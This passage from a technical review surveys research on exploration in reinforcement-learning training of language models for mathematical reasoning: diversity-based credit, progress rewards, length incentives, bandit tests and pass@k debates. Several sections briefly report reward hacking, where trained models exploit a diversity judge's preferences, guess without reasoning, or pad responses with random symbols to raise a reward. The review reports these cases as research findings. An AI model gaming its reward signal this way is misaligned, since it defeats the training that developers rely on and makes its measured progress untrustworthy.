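5. An answer's credit is the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average score of all subsets. This credit replaces the GRPO advantage.

The judge runs only once per problem, and the remaining steps are simple arithmetic. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* had already proposed multiplying reward by diversity, but its algorithm needed a separate value network and a compute-intensive sampling scheme. Orney and colleagues replaced both with the averages over subsets and proved that these averages give an unbiased gradient, up to a constant factor.

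### How a wrong answer can gain credit

Suppose seven of eight answers use the usual strategy and four of those seven are correct, while the eighth uses a new strategy and is wrong. Subsets of four that include the new answer have a mean reward of 0.43 on average, compared with 0.57 for subsets without it. But their diversity is 2/4 instead of 1/4, so their average score is 0.214 instead of 0.143. The average over all subsets is 0.179, and the new answer receives the difference between 0.214 and this average, about 0.036, even though it is wrong.

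An added bonus works differently. As a baseline, Orney and colleagues used GRPO+DIV, which adds $\lambda d$ to each answer's reward. Here $d$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger for answers in smaller clusters. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the credits in the example are:

| Answer | GRPO, no scaling | GRPO+DIV | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual strategy, correct (four answers) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.018 |
| Usual strategy, wrong (three answers) | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.036 |
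| New strategy, wrong (one answer) | −0.50 | −0.07 | 0.036 |

Under GRPO+DIV, a wrong answer gains credit only if its $d$ exceeds the average by more than $p/\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p$ is above 0.5, the difference would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A larger weight would lower this threshold but also make novelty count for more on every other problem. Poly-EPO has no such weight, and a new but wrong strategy can still gain credit on problems the model usually solves.

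In the example, a failed answer using the new strategy earns twice as much as a correct answer. This looks risky, but the incentive weakens as the strategy spreads. If four of the eight answers used it and failed while the other four succeeded with the usual strategy, each failed answer would lose 0.032.

The incentive disappears on problems the model never solves. If all eight answers are wrong, every subset has a mean reward of zero, so every score and every credit is zero. GRPO+DIV would still give a lone new strategy a credit of 0.43. Orney and colleagues call Poly-EPO optimistic because it can favour strategies that have not yet succeeded, but it does so only when another answer in the group is correct. Like RepExp, it cannot directly help the model find its first solution to a problem.

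### Results on mathematics

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for two passes over Polaris-53k, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The judge was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and GRPO+DIV on six sets of test problems, mostly from recent competitions.

Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20 per cent, and its advantage tended to grow with $k$. The untrained base model began to overtake both GRPO and GRPO+DIV at about $k=32$. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that the limit on response length can create or hide such crossings. For one model, there was no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000.

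Majority voting among $k$ answers does not reward a single lucky success, so scattering guesses more widely does not help by itself. Poly-EPO's votes were more spread out than either baseline's, yet its accuracy was equal or better as $k$ increased. At least some of the added variety was therefore useful.

The number of distinct strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 training steps under GRPO, stayed roughly flat under GRPO+DIV, and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. For much of the run, both Poly-EPO and the simple bonus in GRPO+DIV helped the model find at least one correct answer to more training problems than it did under GRPO alone.

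The comparison has two weaknesses. The GRPO baseline averaged its loss over each response's own length, while Poly-EPO divided by a fixed maximum length, so credit assignment was not the only difference between the two runs. The list of training settings also omits the weight of the GRPO+DIV bonus. Since Orney and colleagues criticise such bonuses for depending on careful tuning, a fair test would show results for several weights.

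GRPO and Poly-EPO were also compared by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two tasks with unlimited correct approaches: multiplying large numbers and finding points on a curve. With GRPO, the model soon settled on one successful approach, while with Poly-EPO it found more than five times as many. On the curve task, however, any new point counted as a new strategy, so the model could score well by applying the same method to different numbers.

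### How far to trust the judge

The judge that rewarded variety during the mathematics training also counted the strategies, so the rising count could partly reflect answers that exploit its mistakes. Orney and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They saw models guess the final answer without reasoning or write unintelligible text, and told the judge to put such responses in a cluster that adds nothing to diversity. Pass@k and majority voting provide stronger evidence because they do not depend on the judge. Answers also diverged at earlier tokens under Poly-EPO than under GRPO, but changing the opening word is enough to produce early divergence.

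In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why the distinction matters. They used GPT-5.2 as a judge, and it agreed with human labels on 85 per cent of solution pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other. By its count, 16 correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model used 1.76 approaches on average after GRPO, but only 1.51 to 1.57 after three methods that reward differences in wording, equations or text embeddings. When they trained a model on a judge's diversity score, it learned to exploit that judge's preferences without broadening its approaches. A judge that measures variety well can therefore still be a poor training signal, and Poly-EPO's judge was a much smaller model than GPT-5.2.

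Other methods give no credit to wrong answers, which leaves less room for this kind of gaming. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) also uses a judge to cluster answers by strategy, but gives extra credit only to rare strategies that succeed. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GCPO, which replaces the judge with a text-embedding model. GCPO keeps a problem's total reward fixed and gives a larger share to correct answers that differ from the other correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GCPO averaged 46.9 per cent on five mathematics tests, 8 points higher than with DAPO.

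These gains suggest that a method can benefit from variety without rewarding incorrect answers. Orney and colleagues did not test a version of Poly-EPO that credits only correct answers, so it is unclear how much crediting incorrect ones, its most distinctive feature, contributes to its performance.

The mathematics results also come from a single small base model, with responses capped at 4,096 tokens in training. At that length, the eight solutions the judge compares for each problem total at most about 33,000 tokens. With 32,000-token responses, they would total about 256,000, and Orney and colleagues warn that many judges struggle with long inputs.

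## Exploration within a single chain of thought

A model also has to choose between exploring and exploiting within a single response. Before answering, reasoning models write a chain of thought, which often contains several attempts at the problem. At any point, the model can continue its current approach, check its work, or switch to another approach. Its weights stay fixed while it writes, so it can learn only from the text already in the response. Researchers call this kind of exploration in-context exploration.

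### Switching too early and persisting too long

Suppose the problem is to count the pairs of positive whole numbers that satisfy $xy + 3x + 2y = 2010$. The model could try $x = 1$, $x = 2$ and so on, checking each time whether $y$ is a whole number. There are 502 values to test, so at 20 tokens each this takes about 10,000 tokens. If the limit is 8,000, a model that persists too long with this method runs out of tokens before it can answer. Adding 6 to both sides instead gives $(x+2)(y+3) = 2016$, and the model then needs only a few hundred tokens to count divisors.

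A model can also switch approaches too early. It might find the factorisation after 60 tokens, write "Alternatively", and spend 800 tokens on remainders and graphs before returning to it. Some detours are worthwhile, though. The number 2016 has 36 divisors, but five of them make $x$ or $y$ zero or negative, so a short check corrects the answer from 36 to 31.

### Rewarding progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measure this waste as regret within a response. They split the chain of thought into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". If $J_j$ is the chance of a correct answer when the model has to stop after episode $j$, and $J^*_j$ is the best achievable chance at that point, the regret is

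$$\sum_j \big(J^*_j - J_j\big)$$

Suppose one response has success chances of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 after its four episodes, and another has 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Their regrets relative to a perfect solver are 1.4 and 2.5. GRPO rewards both equally if they each end in the correct answer.

Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) adds a reward for progress, which is the change in $J$ over an episode. An episode can earn this reward without containing a better answer, for example by ruling out a bad approach. Qu and colleagues compare episodes to pulls in a bandit without noise, where each pull should improve the learner's best guess. But the progress rewards in a response add up to its final $J$ minus its initial $J$, which is 0.7 in both examples, so telling them apart requires measuring progress at points within the response. The reinforcement learning version of MRT cuts a chain of thought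 at a random point and samples some responses that answer immediately and others that continue reasoning. Comparing their rewards shows whether more thinking helps at that point.

Qu and colleagues first examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. In responses with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each episode. In those with 41 to 45, it did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping early and taking a majority vote among several immediate answers was often more accurate than continuing to reason with the same compute.

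Qu and colleagues then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the first model's accuracy rose from 54.5 per cent to 55.0 with GRPO and 55.9 with MRT, and the second's rose from 44.9 to 46.0 and 47.1. They describe MRT's gains as two to three times GRPO's, but the difference is only about one percentage point. MRT improved token efficiency more than accuracy. On AIME 2024, the second model needed about a fifth as many tokens to match its starting accuracy under majority voting. A simple length penalty also shortened responses, but it cut the first model's average accuracy to 50.8 per cent. MRT requires more compute during training, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total compute.

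### Why checking matters

Extra attempts help only if the model can recognise a correct one. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that makes up to $k$ independent guesses, each wrong with probability $p$, and checks them perfectly. It fails with probability $p^k$, as in the pass@k formula, but here the model itself picks out a correct guess and gives it as its only answer. If $p = 0.9$, ten guesses raise its success rate from 10 to 65 per cent, but without checking the rate would stay at 10 per cent.

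Setlur and colleagues tested the idea with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In the number game Countdown, checking an equation is much easier than finding one, and the trained models kept improving with 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. In multiplication, where the model was poor at checking, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2 per cent. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks, extra tokens became useful. However, those examples came from a stronger model and may also have taught multiplication itself, so the test does not isolate the effect of checking.

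Penalties for wrong answers also encourage longer searches. When GRPO penalises a wrong response, the model becomes less likely to stop where that response stopped and more likely to continue, perhaps with "Wait". Without these penalties, the number of attempts in Countdown stopped growing and accuracy fell. This mechanism may help explain why removing the penalties hurt performance in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

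The token limit during training can undo this effect, because a response that overruns the limit earns no reward. Models trained on easy problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens did no better with 32,000 tokens at test time than with 8,000. When tested at 16,000 tokens, a model trained with that limit did worse than one trained with a limit of 8,000, because learning from such long responses is noisy.

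The e3 method therefore raises the token limit and the problem difficulty together. It trains on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. As a rule of thumb, Setlur and colleagues choose the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens raises the success rate by no more than a fifth.

Training with e3 raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 35.5 to 43.8 per cent and its pass@32 from 65.2 to 67.2. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), pass@1 rose from 22.2 to 24.7 and pass@32 from 54.9 to 56.1. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit. Setlur and colleagues found that repetition was the main obstacle to going further, and suggested that explicit exploration bonuses might help.

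### Rewarding length

Wang and colleagues use such an incentive in length-incentivised exploration (LIE). They adapt the idea behind UCB by counting how many different states a single response visits, where a state is the last ten tokens. A response of $L$ tokens can visit at most about $L$ states, so visiting more states eventually requires a longer response.

They argue that ordinary sampling rarely produces long responses. If the chance of stopping is at least $\epsilon$ at every token, the probability of a response of length $L$ is less than

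$$(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 8,000 tokens, this limit is about 0.03 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the result the "shallow exploration trap". But models almost never stop in the middle of a sentence, so the true minimum probability of stopping may be tiny. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the limit is 99 per cent, which is almost no constraint. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs provide better evidence, because responses stopped growing and accuracy levelled off at the same time.

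Rewarding the number of states directly failed. The model learned to write random characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and its accuracy fell. LIE instead adds two terms to the usual reward for correctness:

- **Length.** A wrong answer loses $\eta(L_{\text{target}} - L)$ if it is shorter than a target, which is the initial model's response length on that problem plus a fixed increment. With $\eta = 0.3/9000$, an answer that falls 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1. Correct answers lose nothing, however short they are.
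- **Repetition.** A response incurs a fixed penalty if it repeats the same ten-token sequence more than ten times.

The length term still affects training when every answer in a group is wrong. If only one of eight wrong answers falls short of the target length, GRPO's scaling magnifies its penalty, however small the shortfall, as it does with RepExp's bonuses. LIE therefore encourages longer attempts at unsolved problems, where several novelty bonuses no longer apply, but it doesn't favour any particular approach.

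Both terms are necessary, because the model padded its responses with repetition when given only the length term and kept them short when given only the repetition term. Increments of 100 or 500 tokens worked well, but requiring 8,000 more tokens at once led to repetitive loops.

The main experiments add LIE to GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Training allowed 8,192 tokens and testing 32,000. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge:

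| Starting model | Mathematics: GSPO, with LIE | Other subjects: GSPO, with LIE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.6, 38.2 | 49.5, 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4, 53.8 | 66.1, 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 56.3, 58.8 | 70.5, 73.4 |

LIE also raised the mathematics score of a post-trained version of Qwen3-4B by 2.0 points and that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 3.0. A second training stage with a 12,000-token limit raised the 4B base model's score from 53.8 to 56.3.

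LIE models write longer answers, but a larger token budget alone would not have produced these gains. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget at test time, the accuracy of models trained without LIE levelled off or fell, while accuracy with LIE kept rising. There is also some evidence that the extra text contains real exploration. In 40 AIME samples whose reasoning was mapped by another language model, LIE raised the average number of branches at each point from 2.15 to 2.30 and the longest chain of steps from 13.8 to 14.75, both increases of about 7 per cent.

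MRT improved accuracy while slightly shortening responses, whereas LIE improved it by lengthening them. The starting models may explain the difference. MRT started with models that already wrote thousands of tokens per problem, some of which contributed little, while LIE's main experiments used base models that had not yet learned to reason at length.

### Continuing from a summary

Later work changes how the model continues its reasoning as well as how it is trained. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Cache* that with earlier training schedules, progress usually stalls once reasoning exceeds about three or four times the length limit used in training. In their method, the model writes a chain of thought, summarises it in a paragraph or two, discards the original and starts again from the summary. It can then refine the old approach or try a new one, and no single stretch of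 reasoning is longer than those in training.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens scored 40 per cent on the November 2025 HMMT when it used 16,000 tokens and nearly 70 per cent when it used about half a million. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, its accuracy rose from 41 per cent with 16,000 tokens to 58 per cent with 256,000. Working from summaries also helped models without special training, provided they followed instructions well, but training increased the benefit.

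### Language models as bandit players

A more direct test of exploration is to describe a bandit problem to a language model in words and let it choose the arms. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters this way. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 steps and saw its past choices and rewards. With ten arms and a chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65 per cent. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25 per cent. They mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten steps.

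The largest model often calculated the right choice but did not act on it. Schmied and colleagues asked it to calculate UCB scores and then use them to choose an arm. Its calculations identified the right arm 87 per cent of the time. But in 58 per cent of all steps, it calculated correctly and chose the best arm among those it had already tried. In only 22 per cent did it calculate correctly and choose the arm with the highest UCB score.

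Reinforcement learning on bandits led the 2-billion-parameter model to try a larger share of the arms, an increase of 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 for trying an arm for the first time raised the share from about 50 to 70 per cent and reduced regret. The models are older and fairly small, and Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that 50 steps are too few for their 20-arm bandits.

Low regret can hide poor exploration, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five-armed bandits lasting 50 steps and tested them over 300. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model and two fixed rules:

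| Player | Steps on the best arm (%) | Runs that never chose the best arm after step 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 63.1 | 0 |
| Model that learned from worked UCB examples | 81.3 | 6.2 |
| Model rewarded with the bandit's payouts | 79.8 | 1.6 |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 85.7 | 7.8 |
| UCB | 80.6 | 3.1 |
| Always choosing the best average so far | 71.7 | 25.0 |

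The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best arm more often than UCB itself, but it also abandoned that arm for good more often. With 64 runs, the difference is five failures against two, so the rates are uncertain. The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. It usually gave the exploration bonus as

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of pulls of that arm. Proper UCB has the logarithm of the total number of pulls on top, so the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing. With $C = 0.5$ and three pulls, it rises from 0.57 at step 50 to 0.69 at step 300. In the model's version it stays at 0.34, so an unlucky arm may never get another chance.

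In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. For exploitation, they showed models a history of rewards and asked for the best arm. GPT-5-mini was perfect on five-armed bandits, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled with long histories and small differences between arms. When the best arm depended on a context, models did worse than linear regression on the harder problems. On a text-based problem with a non-linear rule, regression found the best arm only 70 per cent of the time but still beat GPT-5.2.

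In the exploration tests, models suggested a few promising options from a very large set, and UCB1 then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. When Mistral-7B suggested ten films per user, the average total reward was 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. GPT-4o also did well at proposing titles for research papers from their abstracts. These models were therefore better at suggesting options than at using data to identify the best one.

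### From bandits to mathematical ideas

Performance on bandit tasks is only indirect evidence of how well a model explores mathematical ideas. Most bandit tests list the arms and report a reward after every pull. In the divisor problem, factorisation is not a listed option, and the model gets no reward until it gives its final answer. It has to come up with the approach and judge whether it is working, so even a model that follows UCB perfectly on bandit tasks may never try adding 6 to both sides to factorise the equation.

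Bandit tests also require a player to average noisy rewards and return to arms that may have been unlucky. This problem doesn't require those skills, because a mathematical argument that fails once will fail again. Poor bandit scores may therefore reflect weak statistical reasoning rather than a lack of ideas. The suggestion tests of Harris and Slivkins are closer to mathematical exploration because the model supplies the options, but they score a paper title by its similarity to the real one, which favours conventional suggestions. The tendency to settle early could plausibly affect both tasks, but none of these three studies measures whether a model that explores better in bandits also solves more mathematics problems.

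## Whether exploration extends what a model can solve

Performance on bandits doesn't show whether a model that explores better also solves more problems, and researchers who study training directly disagree about this. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find with enough attempts. Others argue that it can help a model find solutions it couldn't find before.

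No finite test can fully settle whether exploration extends what a model can solve. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in principle it could already write almost any solution. Researchers therefore count a problem as unsolved if the model fails it in a fixed number of attempts, such as 256. This test is imperfect because a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts still has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

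### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at pass@128.

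The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that its base model missed, but failed on four that the base model solved.

Lower randomness doesn't fully explain the losses. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still fell behind at large $k$. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Small models can therefore learn to solve more problems when a stronger model supplies the solutions, which suggests that ordinary sampling was the obstacle.

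Their controlled comparison of six training algorithms found a smaller effect. On held-out competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1 per cent, and the trained models scored between 67.0 and 69.7, three of them slightly above it. With further training, GRPO's pass@256 fell from 68.3 per cent at step 150 to 63.9 at step 450, while its pass@1 rose from 25.1 to 28.3.

### Lucky final answers

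With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct.

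Researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after DAPO training. They used a smaller reasoning model to judge the chains of thought and checked its reliability by hand. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $k$ up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed ones 10 per cent. The average reward is 0.26, and the average GRPO advantage is 1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for flawed ones. Training therefore favours sound chains whenever they succeed more often than flawed ones. But the model must already write some sound chains, so the argument doesn't show that training can discover the first one.

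Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole dispute. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning chains that reached the right answer on the hardest GSM8K questions each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. A judge that is itself a reasoning model may also accept a trained model's tidy chains more readily than a base model's messier ones.

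### Longer training and wider sampling

Another reply is that most training runs stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA suggested that earlier runs had covered too narrow a range of tasks and ended before real exploration could begin. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer than usual on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. They reported new reasoning patterns and lasting gains in pass@k on some tasks, but losses on others.

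A later version of this training plateaued after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, continued from that point with 512 responses per problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6 per cent chance of including a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 40 per cent chance.

Their theory gives a further reason to sample widely. An update based on a few samples can lower the probability of correct tokens that none of those samples contained. In a simplified model with independent draws, a token with probability $p$ contributes to this effect in proportion to

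$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. A token with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 85 per cent of groups of 16 but only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512. This analysis covers one update to single tokens, however. A whole reasoning path with a probability of one in a million would still be missing from 99.95 per cent of the larger groups.

With roughly equal training time, wider sampling did better:

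| Training after the plateau | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 responses per problem | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 responses per problem | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

Across more than 10,000 test results, the average lead in pass@1 was only 0.33 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report a very small p-value for this lead, but their test compares problems within one pair of training runs, so it can't show whether another pair would give the same result. The gains show that the plateau was not a hard limit, but because they are mainly in pass@1, they don't show that the model solved problems that repeated sampling could not.

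### Gains that larger losses hide

A model can solve new problems even as its average pass@k falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked 976 test problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its data. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by the end it solved only 38 and had lost 152 problems that the base model could solve.

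Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's success rate stays the same and two tests produce one success between them, that success has a 50 per cent chance of falling in the second test. Five successes would all fall there only 3 per cent of the time. The table therefore separates the changes by the number of correct responses behind them:

| Change by the end of training | All problems | At least 2 correct responses | At least 5 correct responses |
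|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| No longer solved | 152 | 91 | 32 |

The evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. One newly solved problem had at least ten correct responses, which is hard to attribute to chance, but most of the others had only one.

Chen and colleagues argue that the policy narrows because training continues on problems the model can already solve. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100 per cent, so further updates can't raise that score but can still narrow the policy. When they trained only on groups of eight wrong answers, penalising each one, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Those groups can include problems the model sometimes solves, because a problem with a 5 per cent success rate produces eight wrong answers about two times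 out of three. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned from problems it could never solve.

A method based on this finding gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 equalled or slightly exceeded the base model's on three larger tests, so there it preserved the base model's coverage more than it extended it. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 10 points higher, a difference of three problems. Stopping ordinary training after five passes also recovered much of the lost coverage.

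*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, and most of the benefit of its proposed method comes from keeping those problems solvable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. That loss does not appear in every average, since all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on MATH-500.

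*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but does not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits the view that training mainly reweights existing behaviour, at least in arithmetic.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 with Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher helps, the gains are not evidence that a model can find such solutions by exploring alone. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models consistently outperformed their base models, but it tested only up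 to 16 attempts, which is too few to test the claim about large $k$.

### Agents that use a search tool

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer without outside help. An agent can also use tools, and what it finds in one step can determine what it does next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may need one search to learn the director's name and another to look up that person, and repeating the first search many times would not replace the second.

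*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds when each run has at most $T$ rounds of tool use. The estimator is the same as for ordinary pass@k.

They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question, only two of which were relevant. One copy learned from 200 worked examples. Another trained with GRPO on the same 200 problems and received a reward only for a correct final answer. The researchers then drew 64 runs per test problem and counted the problems that each model solved at least once, with up to five searches per run:

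| Test (100 problems each) | Base model | Worked examples | GRPO | Gained and lost by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3, 3 |
| Comparisons that need two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5, 1 |
| "Bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5, 1 |

On bridge questions, the GRPO model overtook the base model as the number of runs increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. With one run, the GRPO model scored 33.5 per cent and the base model 36.3. The two were almost level at four runs, and at 64 runs the GRPO model led by 81 per cent to 77. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could solve.

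They attribute the gain to better use of search results. Neither model benefited much from searches after the second. On the five bridge questions that only the GRPO model solved, the base model had found the first relevant paragraph but failed to use it for a successful second search. GRPO also kept the agent's searches varied. In 64 runs, the GRPO model averaged 45.5 different search sequences, the base model 40.1, and the model trained on worked examples 14.7. Those examples followed a fixed template, so that model's poor result on bridge questions may be weak evidence about imitation in general.

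Two further tests of the mechanism are inconclusive. The base model assigned lower probability to the GRPO agent's reasoning than to its search queries, but the same was true of the agent trained on worked examples. When the researchers paired each of the two models' searches with each model's reasoning, all four combinations answered 10 to 12 of about 80 questions correctly.

The expansion is also small compared with the likely noise. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the five gains and one loss on bridge questions would occur 22 per cent of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. But the model also solved five more mathematics problems after training on search examples that contained no mathematics, so a net gain of four on bridge questions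 is not remarkable. All the results come from one training run per method, at a single temperature.

Failing a problem 64 times does not prove that the base model could never solve it. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies the base model already had. Their result is better evidence that training made some rare solutions easier to reach than that it created new ones.

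Another experiment added a novelty bonus of 0.1 to the reward when a run retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other run in the batch had retrieved. A memory conflict on a shared computer stopped this experiment at step 700 of 1,000. By then the agent solved 78 bridge questions, having gained four and lost three relative to the base model. This is a smaller expansion than plain GRPO achieved, but plain GRPO had also solved only 78 at step 850. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the bonus helped or hurt.

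### Contamination and misleading rewards

Qwen models appear in most of these studies, and they can respond unusually to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, the gain must have come from strengthening something the model could already do.

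One possible explanation is that the model had memorised test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. The model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, but could not do this with questions from a test released after the model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards consistently improved performance.

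Contamination can also distort the disputed results at large $k$. A base model that has memorised a solution may reproduce it once in a few hundred attempts, and training may then make it easier to recall. Reinforcement learning would then seem to have made existing reasoning more likely, even if neither the base model nor the trained one had reasoned its way to the answer.

Answer format causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed answer in it was right, which raised the base model's scores on every test. A stricter rule would have made training look better by rewarding the model for learning where to put its answer. They suggest that learning the format partly explains why very short training runs, or runs with flawed rewards, can produce large gains.

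### What would make a result convincing

These problems suggest six conditions for a study of exploration:

- **Equal compute and samples.** The comparison should include discarded responses and any extra models used for judging.
- **Tuned temperature and entropy baselines.** These are the simplest ways to increase variety, so a new method should beat them. Li and Li did include entropy-based methods. On mathematics, their method's lead in average accuracy was 2.8 points over GRPO but only 1.6 over the best of these methods.
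- **Several training runs.** Many of the reported gains are no larger than the differences between seeds.
- **More than one model family.** The results with random rewards show how much the starting model can matter.
- **Uncontaminated tests.** Problems should be newly generated or newer than the model.
- **Both pass@1 and large-k scores.** A count of problems gained and lost would also show what an average conceals.

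The table compares the main training experiments on reasoning with this list. It omits the study by Yue and colleagues, which mostly tested models that others had trained.

| Study | Budget | Baselines and controls | Models and repeats | Newest or generated tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Equal samples at test time | Base models, with entropy matched | Qwen and Llama, one checkpoint per setting | Programming problems up to January 2025 | Pass@1 to pass@1024 |
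| Liu and colleagues | Similar training time | 16 responses per problem | One small model, one run per method | Generated puzzles | Mainly pass@1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Equal steps, with extra sampling for their method | GRPO, two other methods and early stopping | One Qwen model, one run per method | AIME 2025 | Pass@1 to pass@256 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Same problems, but a shorter run with the bonus | Base model and worked examples, at one temperature | One Qwen model, one run per method | None newer than the model | Pass@1 to pass@64 |
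| Li and Li (LAD) | Same training cost as GRPO | GRPO, FlowRL and three entropy-based methods | Several models | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy in mathematics, pass@16 in programming |
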